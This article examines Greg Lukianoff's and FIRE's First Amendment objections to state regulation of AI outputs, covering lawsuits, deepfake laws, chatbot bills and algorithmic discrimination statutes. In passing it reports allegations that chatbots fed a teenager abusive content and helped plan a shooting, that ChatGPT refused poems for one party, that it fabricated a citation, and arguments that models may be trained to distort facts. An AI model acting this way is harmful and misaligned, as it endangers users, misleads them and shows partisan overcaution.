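# Greg Lukianoff's free-speech objections to state regulation of AI outputs

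## Lukianoff, FIRE and the claim that AI outputs are protected speech

Greg Lukianoff is an American First Amendment lawyer and president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit where he has worked since 2001. Outside the law, he is best known for co-writing *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a 2018 book about overprotection and intolerance on American campuses. He places himself on the political left. Since 2024 he has argued that laws on artificial intelligence endanger free speech, especially laws that cover AI outputs, meaning the text, images, audio or video that an AI system produces in response to a user.

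FIRE began in 1999 as a defender of students and professors. In 2022 it dropped "Education" from its name and took on free-speech disputes beyond the campus. It sues, publishes research and files briefs in other people's cases. By early 2024 it was challenging state internet laws in court, including a Utah law that required age checks for social media users. Much of the position on AI that people associate with Lukianoff comes from FIRE's staff. He has mainly made an argument about knowledge, while FIRE's lawyers have made the constitutional one. Either argument could fail without undermining the other.

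### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech, but it places no duty on private companies. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse certain questions therefore does not violate the Constitution. FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment*, a Q&A for general readers, treats such refusals as the developer's protected choice.

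Courts generally review a law restricting speech more strictly if it applies because of what the speech says. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight applies whatever the speaker says, and courts review such rules fairly leniently. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Most content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Courts are also wary of compelled speech, where the government forces someone to say something, such as a label on their work, though they tolerate some plain factual disclosures in advertising.

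This protection has exceptions. FIRE lists incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation and speech integral to a crime, and accepts that they also apply when someone uses AI. A person who has ChatGPT write a story in which Lukianoff burns down FIRE's office, then spreads it as fact, is as liable for defamation as if they had typed every word. Lukianoff took a similar position before Congress in 2024. When a congressman asked whether people have a right to distribute deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images, he said that of course they do. The congressman then added an intent to interfere in an election, and Lukianoff replied that additional steps could make it criminal.

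### The knowledge argument

That exchange took place on February 6, 2024, at a hearing of a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, began by arguing that knowledge is hard to get because the senses mislead. He said people approach the truth by repeatedly testing claims and throwing out the false ones. That work is "necessarily de-centralized", he argued, and requires information to move freely, including information that looks wrong or useless at the time.

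The printing press, the telegraph, radio and the internet each sped this process up by making information easier to share, and Lukianoff expected AI to do more than any of them. He conceded that the printing press had caused profound disruption in Europe at first, but argued that the long-run gain to art and science outweighed it.

Lukianoff feared a government monopoly on advanced AI or, more likely, regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting a handful of existing companies. Those companies and their regulators would then decide for everyone else, in the name of safety, which ideas "and even questions" are acceptable. He wanted many competing models because he thought today's models already carry the biases of the experts and graduates who build them. Without rivals, a dominant system could fill the world with official facts that nobody has good reason to trust.

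As an example, Lukianoff told the hearing that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem praising the Republican chair, Jim Jordan, and that across the subcommittee it refused only for Republicans, according to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. The senior Democrat, Stacey Plaskett, promptly entered a ChatGPT poem about Jordan into the record, and later added several about his Republican colleagues. Lukianoff answered that the results vary from one attempt to the next but consistently favor one side. A few poems from one chatbot are weak evidence for or against that claim.

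The argument is weakest where it links regulation to concentration. Lukianoff named no AI statute and gave no figures on what compliance costs a small developer. The link seems plausible for a rule that requires a license to release a model, since a large company can absorb that cost and a start-up may not. It seems much less plausible for a law that punishes people who circulate forged recordings. Computing costs also keep many potential competitors out of the market, regardless of legislation. The argument therefore gives much more reason to worry about some AI laws than others, but the 2024 testimony contains little that would help a legislator tell them apart.

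Lukianoff has since added to his account of that testimony. In April 2026, he and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* with the institute. They recalled that in 2024 Lukianoff had also described AI systems as built out of words and numbers, and so in an important sense made of speech. He did not make this point in his written testimony, and the official transcript does not record it in his spoken statement or his answers to members. The closest he came was a passing reference to "freedom to code". The difference matters because the 2024 argument concerned the consequences of regulation, whereas the later one would make almost any control on outputs a free-speech problem from the outset. The later argument is also weak on its own, because the software in an insulin pump consists of words and numbers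 too, and nobody thinks a safety standard for insulin pumps censors anyone.

FIRE's best-known attempt to support the knowledge argument with evidence is a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024). Lukianoff did not write it; FIRE (2025) names the author as Nico Perrino, its executive vice president. Perrino argued that the number of humans available to propose and test hypotheses no longer limits the production of knowledge, because machines can now help. His one measured result came from a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had reported that AI enabled a materials laboratory to discover 44% more compounds. MIT reportedly disavowed that study in 2025, so the figure should not count as evidence, and FIRE's republished copy of the article has no correction. The article's only other support is a forecast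 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, made by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI. The idea that AI can speed up discovery doesn't depend on the MIT paper and has better support now than it had in 2024.

### Whose speech is it?

Even if AI advances knowledge as much as Lukianoff hopes, it wouldn't follow that the Constitution protects its outputs. Microscopes produce knowledge too, and governments regulate them like any other equipment. FIRE's lawyers have to identify people whose speech a law restricts, and they are clear that those are the people who make and use the AI, not the AI itself. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, notes that no party in any case FIRE knew of had claimed rights for an AI system.

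The brief begins with the developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer selects the text that a model learns from, then rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. FIRE regards these decisions as editorial judgment, a speaker's choice of what to include, exclude or emphasize. It relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not make parade organizers include a group they did not want. Choosing the marchers shapes what the parade expresses, and FIRE's lawyers think choosing training material shapes outputs in the same way. They add that the majority cited *Hurley* in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform compiling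 other people's posts into a feed makes expressive choices of its own.

Users have a free-speech claim because they use AI systems to create speech, and courts protect the creation of speech as well as the finished product. In a 2010 case about tattooing, a federal appeals court said it had never distinguished between the process of writing and the resulting essay. Otherwise, a government could ban the writing of books without banning the books themselves.

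The Supreme Court recognized in 1969 that listeners have a right to receive information, and Perrino put that right at the center of his article. *AI & the First Amendment* (Coleman, 2026), a slide presentation on the Kentucky legislature's website, adds deployers, meaning the hospitals, banks and shops that use an AI system.

Suppose a state law forbids chatbots to ridicule officeholders, and a user asks one for a mock press release in which the governor appoints a Minister of Good News. The law overrides the developer's choice to train a model that will write political satire, much as it would override a magazine's choice of cartoons. The user picked the target and the joke, rejected a flat first draft and asked for something sharper, so the satire is the user's in roughly the way a speech belongs to the politician who ordered it from a speechwriter. The user's friends lose the chance to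 read a piece of political comment. The law is content-based and favors the governor's side, so it would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge. If the user had instead asked for a realistic news story about an invented bribe and passed it off as true, defamation law could apply, and none of these people could rely on the First Amendment to protect a knowing lie.

The user's and developer's speech claims are weaker if the user types only "make me laugh" and the chatbot responds with a joke about a governor. The user has contributed almost nothing to the joke, and the developer has probably never considered that governor. The argument for protecting the joke then depends mostly on readers' right to receive it.

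### Outputs that nobody planned

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in her separate opinion in *Moody*. She thought the First Amendment protects a platform that uses an algorithm to find and delete content its staff have decided to exclude, since the algorithm only carries out their decision. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. If the tool determines what counts as hateful, perhaps no human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice.

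FIRE correctly replied that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and suggested only that the answer "might" differ. FIRE's lawyers also argued that no developer really gives up control to the model, because the model learned what "hateful" means from human selection, feedback and fine-tuning. This argument works well for outputs that a developer intended, such as a refusal to produce slurs, but less well for others. FIRE itself concedes in its questions and answers that AI systems often have emergent properties that are hard to anticipate, and that some biases in their outputs may not be anyone's deliberate choice.

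Two of FIRE's arguments are also in tension. In the brief, its lawyers call an LLM a "product and transmitter of its developer's expression". In the questions and answers, FIRE suggests that developers may be able to claim immunity under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide, because outputs depend on what the user typed. Both arguments could be true of different parts of one answer, but a developer that has claimed outputs as its own expression in one case will have some trouble attributing them to someone else in another.

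Peter Salib, a law professor, presses the same difficulty much harder in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers build these systems to be able to produce almost anything, including ideas that neither they nor their users have thought of or would endorse. Salib's conclusion is weaker than his title, since he places outputs in First Amendment categories that receive less protection. These categories include listening and the use of loudspeakers, which are not speech themselves but help people to speak and hear. On that view, a state has more, but not unlimited, room to regulate outputs for safety.

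*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, uses precedent to argue the opposite. Courts have protected flag burning and the wearing of armbands as conduct that conveys a message, so AEI reasons that it would be odd to protect wordless acts but not actual words. This probably assumes what Salib disputes. A person who burns a flag means something by it, and Salib asks who means the chatbot's sentence. AEI also cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech because people can read and assess it. But the same judges upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law was aimed at what the code did, so showing that something is speech doesn't always defeat a regulation.

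The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position. He argues that an AI system has no free-speech rights, but that a law restricting its outputs can still violate the rights of people who speak through it or want to read what it produces, so courts should ask, as usual, whether the law restricts speech based on its content or viewpoint. This seems the most defensible reading of current doctrine, and it is enough to defeat the ban on satire. It helps less against a law that requires a developer to test a model or keep records about it, since readers lose nothing directly. To object to such a law, FIRE needs its claim about developers, which is the part of its argument that Barrett and Salib challenge most effectively.

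### Lawsuits over what chatbots told people

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case to put these theories before a judge. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October for wrongful death, negligence and deceptive practices, among other claims. According to the National Constitution Center, she alleged that characters modeled on *Game of Thrones* had offered him sexually exploitative and abusive content. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that listeners have a right to receive speech regardless of its source.

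Judge Anne Conway refused on May 21, 2025. The Free Speech Center reported that she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights. That was a gain for the listener theory, but the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had relied on comparisons with video games and social media, and Conway found that it never explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". The University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment* notes that she drew on Barrett's opinion and left room for later evidence to change the answer.

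A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must normally wait until the end of the case to appeal. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE filed a brief in support on June 23, 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed another with the Center for Democracy & Technology. Like FIRE, EFF stressed the choices of creators and users and the right to receive information. FIRE argued that an early appeal was important because the first rulings on a new technology tend to last. It cited a 1997 decision on Section 230 whose interpretation of the law was later adopted by hundreds of courts.

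The best argument in the brief concerns defamation. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them, and defamation requires a false statement of fact. FIRE argued that if outputs are not speech, they cannot defame anyone, and those suits make no sense. This shows that the law already treats outputs as statements with meaning, but it doesn't settle Barrett's question of whose statements they are.

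FIRE also pointed to decades of rulings against people who blamed films, songs or broadcasts for a death or a crime. In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that a minor's addiction to television violence had led him to commit violence. The precedent is close, but less so than FIRE suggests, because a network sends everyone the same program, while a chatbot composes its replies for one person, partly from what that person has just told it. Garcia also attacked the product's design, including how human the characters seemed. FIRE responded by citing a 2025 Illinois ruling on video games, in which the judge rejected a similar attempt to separate design from content and compared it to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

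FIRE's warnings about the consequences go further than the ruling does. Conway declined to decide whether outputs are protected, and even Salib's approach leaves users and readers grounds to sue. FIRE's lawyers nevertheless asked whether a government could now bar AI systems from criticizing officials, or make them erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their answers. Later, after Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI over a ranking of presidents, FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* predicted that without protection nothing would stop officials from mandating outputs. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, raises the more modest worry that a rule judges write with Setzer's case in mind would also govern every other conversation with AI. Headlines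 about teenage suicides dominate the debate, it argues, while 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, use AI to find information.

The case ended before the court answered the question more fully. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several such suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

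The dispute has since moved to OpenAI. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These are ordinary tort defenses, and a judge could accept them without ruling on the constitutional question. The widow has nonetheless told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her allegations make a broad claim of protection harder to defend, because FIRE itself accepts that speech integral to a crime is unprotected. If ChatGPT did help to plan a killing, its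 answers may fall within that exception even if every other output counts as speech.

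## Laws on deepfakes, AI labels and companion chatbots

Lukianoff did not tell Congress which "additional steps" would turn a lawful deepfake into an unlawful one. Later in 2024, California passed two laws that tried to define when an election deepfake is unlawful. Both relied on civil suits rather than prosecution. FIRE's staff and lawyers opposed both laws.

### California's two election laws

AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly distributing, "with malice", election material that contained "materially deceptive content", meaning digitally created or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The ban covered content that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that might falsely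 undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Satire was legal only with a label, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in text no smaller than any other text in it.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. These platforms had to let residents report deceptive content, answer each report within 36 hours, and take down prohibited fakes within 72 hours during roughly the same period. Outside that period, they had to label some fakes instead of removing them. Unlike AB 2839, AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a label, but it did not define satire.

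Both bills were already before the legislature when a parody video gave them new urgency. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", uploaded "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it that day without the parody label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. He signed both bills on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

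The video met most of AB 2839's conditions. Software had made the voice, Harris had never said the words, and they could plausibly have cost her votes. It's less clear that a reasonable person would have believed the recording, given its title and jokes, but the state's lawyers argued that a voter could have. Kohls could have complied by adding the label, which by his account would have filled the frame. AB 2655 would have given YouTube or X three days to decide whether the video was satire. The law let a candidate sue over a fake that a platform left up, but gave Kohls no similar claim if a platform took down his joke.

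In *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, compared the label requirement to making a comedian announce every joke in advance. He also warned that AB 2839 could apply to someone who shared a fake to expose it. The law's "malice" requirement might not protect that person, because in defamation cases about public figures, malice has little to do with ill will. It means knowing that a statement is false, or not caring whether it is, and a person exposing a fake knows that it is fake. Their better defense would be that nobody reading "this is fake" above a video would take it for real, so Terr's warning was reasonable, if overstated.

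In a second statement he said that AB 2839 "criminalizes" such sharing, which is wrong, since the law created civil claims. Terr was more persuasive about AB 2655 in *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*. He expected political rivals to flood platforms with complaints and platforms to respond by deleting anything doubtful, as he said they already do with copyright complaints.

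### How the courts ruled

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought that replying to a false video was a less restrictive remedy than banning it. He found that the label required on satire was compelled speech and was so large that it obscured the joke. He left in place only a provision on spoken disclosures in audio recordings, and suggested that a narrower labeling rule might survive.

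AB 2655 failed for a different reason. On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that it conflicted with the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. According to Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the state had argued that the targeted deepfakes were harmful lies that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez didn't need to decide that. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated August 20, barred enforcement against X Corp. and the video site Rumble but left the platforms' free-speech claims undecided, so it doesn't support FIRE's constitutional argument. The docket compiled by Pollard (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, shows that the state had agreed in November 2024 to hold off enforcing the law, so Terr's prediction about mass deletion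 was never tested.

Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds on August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He went further than he had the year before, this time rejecting the audio provision too. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but ignored fakes that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. He also found the law too vague, because nobody could say in advance whether a fake would harm a candidate's prospects. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might repel some voters and delight others. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, she took no position.

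His order protects fewer people than his reasoning might suggest. It bars California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer. Another satirist would have to persuade a court again, but could cite this favorable ruling. The law also let private recipients sue, and an order directed at state officials may not stop them.

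California appealed on September 19, 2025, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers. The briefs it describes concern AB 2655, which the state asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate. The challengers replied that California had not shown that the targeted content had deceived any voter, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. MediaPost also reported that Kohls's video was still on YouTube, labeled as parody and as "altered or synthetic content".

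### Can voters rely on a reply?

FIRE joined the appeal on March 18, 2026. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) argued that California offered only conjecture, since no evidence suggests that deepfakes have meaningfully affected an American election. Mendez had already rejected a version of this argument in the AB 2839 case. He cited robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary, and expert evidence that deepfakes can change how people vote or whether they vote at all. FIRE is probably right that no deepfake has decided an American election, but that is a very high bar for showing harm, since a forged call that keeps someone from voting harms that voter even if the result is the same.

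The brief is stronger on how much AB 2655 would have removed. Campaigns sometimes make videos in which a synthetic voice reads out words that an opponent really wrote. FIRE's lawyers argued that the law would have removed such a video even though it conveys the opponent's real opinion and only the recording is fake. Their example of a neighbor's post about a candidate's property line is weaker than it seems, because the law would have applied to that post only if the neighbor had faked a recording.

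The fullest defense of AB 2839 came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that says it is wary of online censorship. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed in April 2025, took no position on Kohls's own videos. It argued that a court shouldn't strike down a whole law because of its worst applications, and that many applications of this one resembled restrictions courts already accept. For example, a fake election official announcing the wrong voting date is close to impersonating a government officer, which is a crime. A forged endorsement is close to the unlawful use of someone's name or likeness, and EPIC cited old cases in which courts had granted remedies for such use in politics.

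EPIC then disputed that true speech can be relied on to correct false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, anyone could in principle check a claim against a list of recipients, but there is no list of everything a candidate has said. EPIC cited research showing that people are bad at spotting deepfakes and overrate their ability to do so, and a 2018 study in which false stories on Twitter were 70% more likely to be shared than true ones. That study covered false news in general, so it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes. EPIC's example from 2024 supports both sides. A Russian-made video of someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours, but intelligence agencies had publicly called it fake by October 25, eleven days before the vote.

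Mendez was not persuaded. He thought viewpoint discrimination tainted every application of AB 2839, and he noted that EPIC itself had conceded that the law went further than the older rules. The challengers' expert had pointed to crowdsourced fact-checks on X as a working alternative, and California had not shown that such tools would fail.

The two sides are closer on timing than they appear in their briefs. FIRE's lawyers quote Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it, and they criticize the 120-day ban partly because candidates have months to respond. By the same reasoning, a reply does much less good against a fake released the night before polls open. A law that covered only the last few days, and only lies about when, where or how to vote, would be much harder to attack on these grounds. Mendez suggested limiting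 the law to false statements about voting procedures.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of a candidate before an election without the candidate's consent and with the intent to influence the election. The law has no exception for parody, and since 2024 a candidate convicted under it can lose the right to hold office. By FIRE's reasoning, the law is at least as objectionable as AB 2839, yet it remains enforceable.

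Kohls challenged it in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), again the challengers' own account, explains why they initially lost. In January 2025 a federal judge found that the law didn't cover Kohls's videos, because he had labeled them as parody. Franson had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video, so she could sue, but she had waited too long to claim an emergency, having known about the law since she voted for it in 2023. The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026, and later declined to rehear the case. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional, which remains open in this case and in a separate challenge by X Corp.

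Minnesota also damaged its own case. One of its experts, Jeff Hancock, had submitted a declaration on the question that had decided the California case, whether free speech could adequately counter deepfakes. He argued that it could not. The judge excluded the whole declaration because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

The Minnesota ruling also shows that a label can determine whether the law applies. The law didn't cover Kohls's video because of the title he gave it, but people who shared it without a label were at risk.

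### Watermarks and disclosures

Other bills would require labels on AI content whatever its subject. Washington's HB 1170, as FIRE described it in 2025, would require AI companies to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a tool that detects it. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* calls this compelled speech, even when the required speech is only metadata. FIRE accepts some factual labels on products, such as meat's country of origin, but it objects that HB 1170 covers nearly all AI media without aiming at any particular harm.

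FIRE also makes the practical argument that a marker would make honest users' work look suspicious, while forgers would use foreign or unmarked tools. People might then trust an unmarked forgery more than they do today, because they would assume that anything made with AI carries a marker. The bill would have this weakness even if courts upheld it.

The constitutional objection is weaker here than it was against AB 2839. Mendez rejected a label that covered the screen and ruined the joke. A hidden marker does neither, because viewers would notice it only if they looked for it. FIRE's position is also slightly awkward. In the same article, it complains that no reliable technology can detect AI media and warns that candidates will exploit this by challenging any campaign material they dislike. HB 1170 was an attempt to supply some of that missing technology.

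Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, but a federal district court refused to block it. The state has since urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law requires a company to describe its own product, which is less intrusive than making a satirist label a joke.

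### Is existing law enough?

These objections rest on FIRE's claim that states already have the laws they need. FIRE points to laws against fraud, defamation and appropriation, meaning the commercial use of a person's name or likeness without permission. Mendez relied on a similar list, adding privacy and copyright. These laws would handle some deepfakes well. If a rival forges a recording of a candidate taking a bribe and publishes it as real, the candidate has a strong defamation claim.

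Defamation and fraud laws fit other cases badly. The fake Biden robocall didn't necessarily damage Biden's reputation, and it didn't take money from the voters who heard it. It harmed their vote, which neither kind of law, as FIRE describes them, was designed to protect. Laws against voter suppression or impersonation fit better, which suggests that a state should extend those before it writes a general ban on political deepfakes.

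A defamation suit can also take years, and damages awarded after an election don't change its result. The candidate has to find whoever made the fake, who may be anonymous or abroad, and Section 230 usually prevents a suit against the platform that spread it. AB 2839 would have been hard to enforce against anonymous makers too. AB 2655 avoided this problem by targeting platforms, which is why it conflicted with federal law.

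FIRE's claim is least convincing for fake intimate images. Defamation requires a false statement that people could take as fact, so a fake nude that its maker openly calls fake may not qualify, however much it humiliates the person shown. Minnesota's legislature evidently saw a gap, because it placed its 2023 election offense between two measures against sexual deepfakes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress can make exceptions to it.

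Terr's warning about hasty deletion also applies to the federal deadline, since a platform risks less by removing too much than by removing too little. But the judgment is easier than under AB 2655, which would have required platform staff to predict how a joke would affect an election. Under the federal law, staff can usually see whether an image is sexual, although they may have to take the complainant's word about consent.

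Minnesota went further in 2026 by banning nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and xAI has challenged the ban. A law against a tool is harder to defend in principle than a law against publishing what it makes, because it applies before anyone has published anything. FIRE argues that the Supreme Court has never allowed a broad ban on a technology merely because people might misuse it. That argument is much stronger for a general image generator than for an app that only makes fake nudes of people without their consent.

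The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would cover far more than sexual images. It would give people a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, and require platforms to remove unauthorized copies on request. FIRE opposed a related bill in North Dakota, HB 1320, which failed. It would have made it a crime to produce or even possess a deceptive deepfake without the subject's consent, and FIRE compared it to requiring a painter to get permission from everyone in a busy park. The comparison only partly fits NO FAKES, which is narrower, with exceptions for news, commentary and parody. Terr's objection still applies to its removal system, because a platform would have to judge quickly whether a video is parody.

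### Companion chatbots

The deaths behind lawsuits such as *Garcia* have prompted bills to regulate chatbot conversations, which may involve no forgery. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies check users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance. Chatbots would have to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every 30 minutes afterward, that they are not human. Companies could face fines of up to $100,000 over chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide or violence.

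The age checks burden the most speech. Adults would have to prove their age before asking a chatbot anything, including questions they would rather not have linked to their name. FIRE has already sued over a similar requirement for social media in Utah. The reminders are a milder form of compelled speech than California's satire label, since they state a fact about the company's own product. They would interrupt a role-playing story, but a 14-year-old who has come to think of a chatbot as a person may need that.

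The ban on soliciting minors is the easiest part to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. "Encourage" is vaguer, so a company facing a six-figure fine might program its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, including one with a teenager asking for help.

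## Algorithmic discrimination laws and federal preemption

Lukianoff also opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment or impact produced by an automated system) because he fears that fines will push companies to make chatbots avoid whole subjects. His most detailed writing on AI, most of it co-authored, is about these laws. He mainly criticizes a Colorado law that never took effect and a Texas bill that its sponsor rewrote before it passed.

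### What Colorado and Texas enacted

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision materially affects whether someone gets education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service, or what they pay for it.

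Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers owed that care only for the uses they intended and contracted for, and had to document their training data, bias testing and known limitations. Deployers had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to tell people when AI would help decide their case, explain any adverse decision and offer an appeal. A company that followed these rules was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, proved otherwise.

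Lukianoff and his FIRE colleague Adam Goldstein described most of this correctly in *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie* (2025). They said the law made everyone in the software supply chain jointly liable for discrimination, but it contains no such rule. Their warning about "mom-and-pop landlords" is partly right. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees who used a purchased system as its developer intended could generally skip the risk program and the annual assessment, but still had to use reasonable care and notify applicants.

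Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, first proposed a bill similar to Colorado's. *H.B. No. 1709* would have imposed duties of reasonable care on developers, distributors and deployers, and required annual impact assessments and written "High-Risk Reports". It included decisions about criminal sentences, utilities and voting, which Colorado's list left out, but it covered an AI system only if the system's output counted for more than any other factor in the decision. The bill died in committee, and in March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much weaker version, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas*.

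That version became the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on one group from a rule that looks neutral, does not by itself prove that intent. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and penalties can reach $200,000. A developer is not liable for someone else's unlawful use of its system.

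Lukianoff and Goldstein acknowledged that the intent requirement set Texas "slightly apart" from Colorado, but then argued that developers under both laws would have to anticipate every conceivable disparate impact, which is wrong about Texas. Their opening examples of regulated decisions were a bank loan, a second job interview and an insurance policy. Only the job interview clearly falls under the Texas ban on discrimination, which exempts insurers that existing insurance discrimination rules cover and treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law.

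### From liability to false answers

Lukianoff, Thierer and the policy analyst Dean Ball set out the causal claim in spring 2025, in the R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. If a state makes companies liable for unequal results, they argued, developers will avoid anything that might produce them. They predicted that developers would train models to hedge or distort facts that could embarrass the companies in court, and that people would stop trusting what AI tells them. Since Lukianoff expects AI to become a main source of knowledge, he regards that loss of trust as a loss of knowledge. A few months later, he and Goldstein wrote more bluntly that companies would be teaching machines "to lie to us when the truth might be upsetting".

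The spring essay opens with an analogy in which a bigot discriminates against a couple, and the authorities fine a library and a publisher after discovering that borrowed books inspired him. This is a good argument against a law that punishes a chatbot company because a user read something and then behaved badly, but a much weaker one against Colorado's law, which dealt with systems that take part in the decision. A company that sells software to rank tenants is closer to a consultant who advises landlords on whom to reject than to a library.

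The authors also compared state regulators to the "Precrime" police in *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The comparison is partly fair, because Colorado's attorney general could have sued a company for skipping its impact assessment even if nobody had suffered discrimination. But companies would have done their own assessments, and the law did not require official approval before they released a system. Most safety law also requires precautions before anyone gets hurt.

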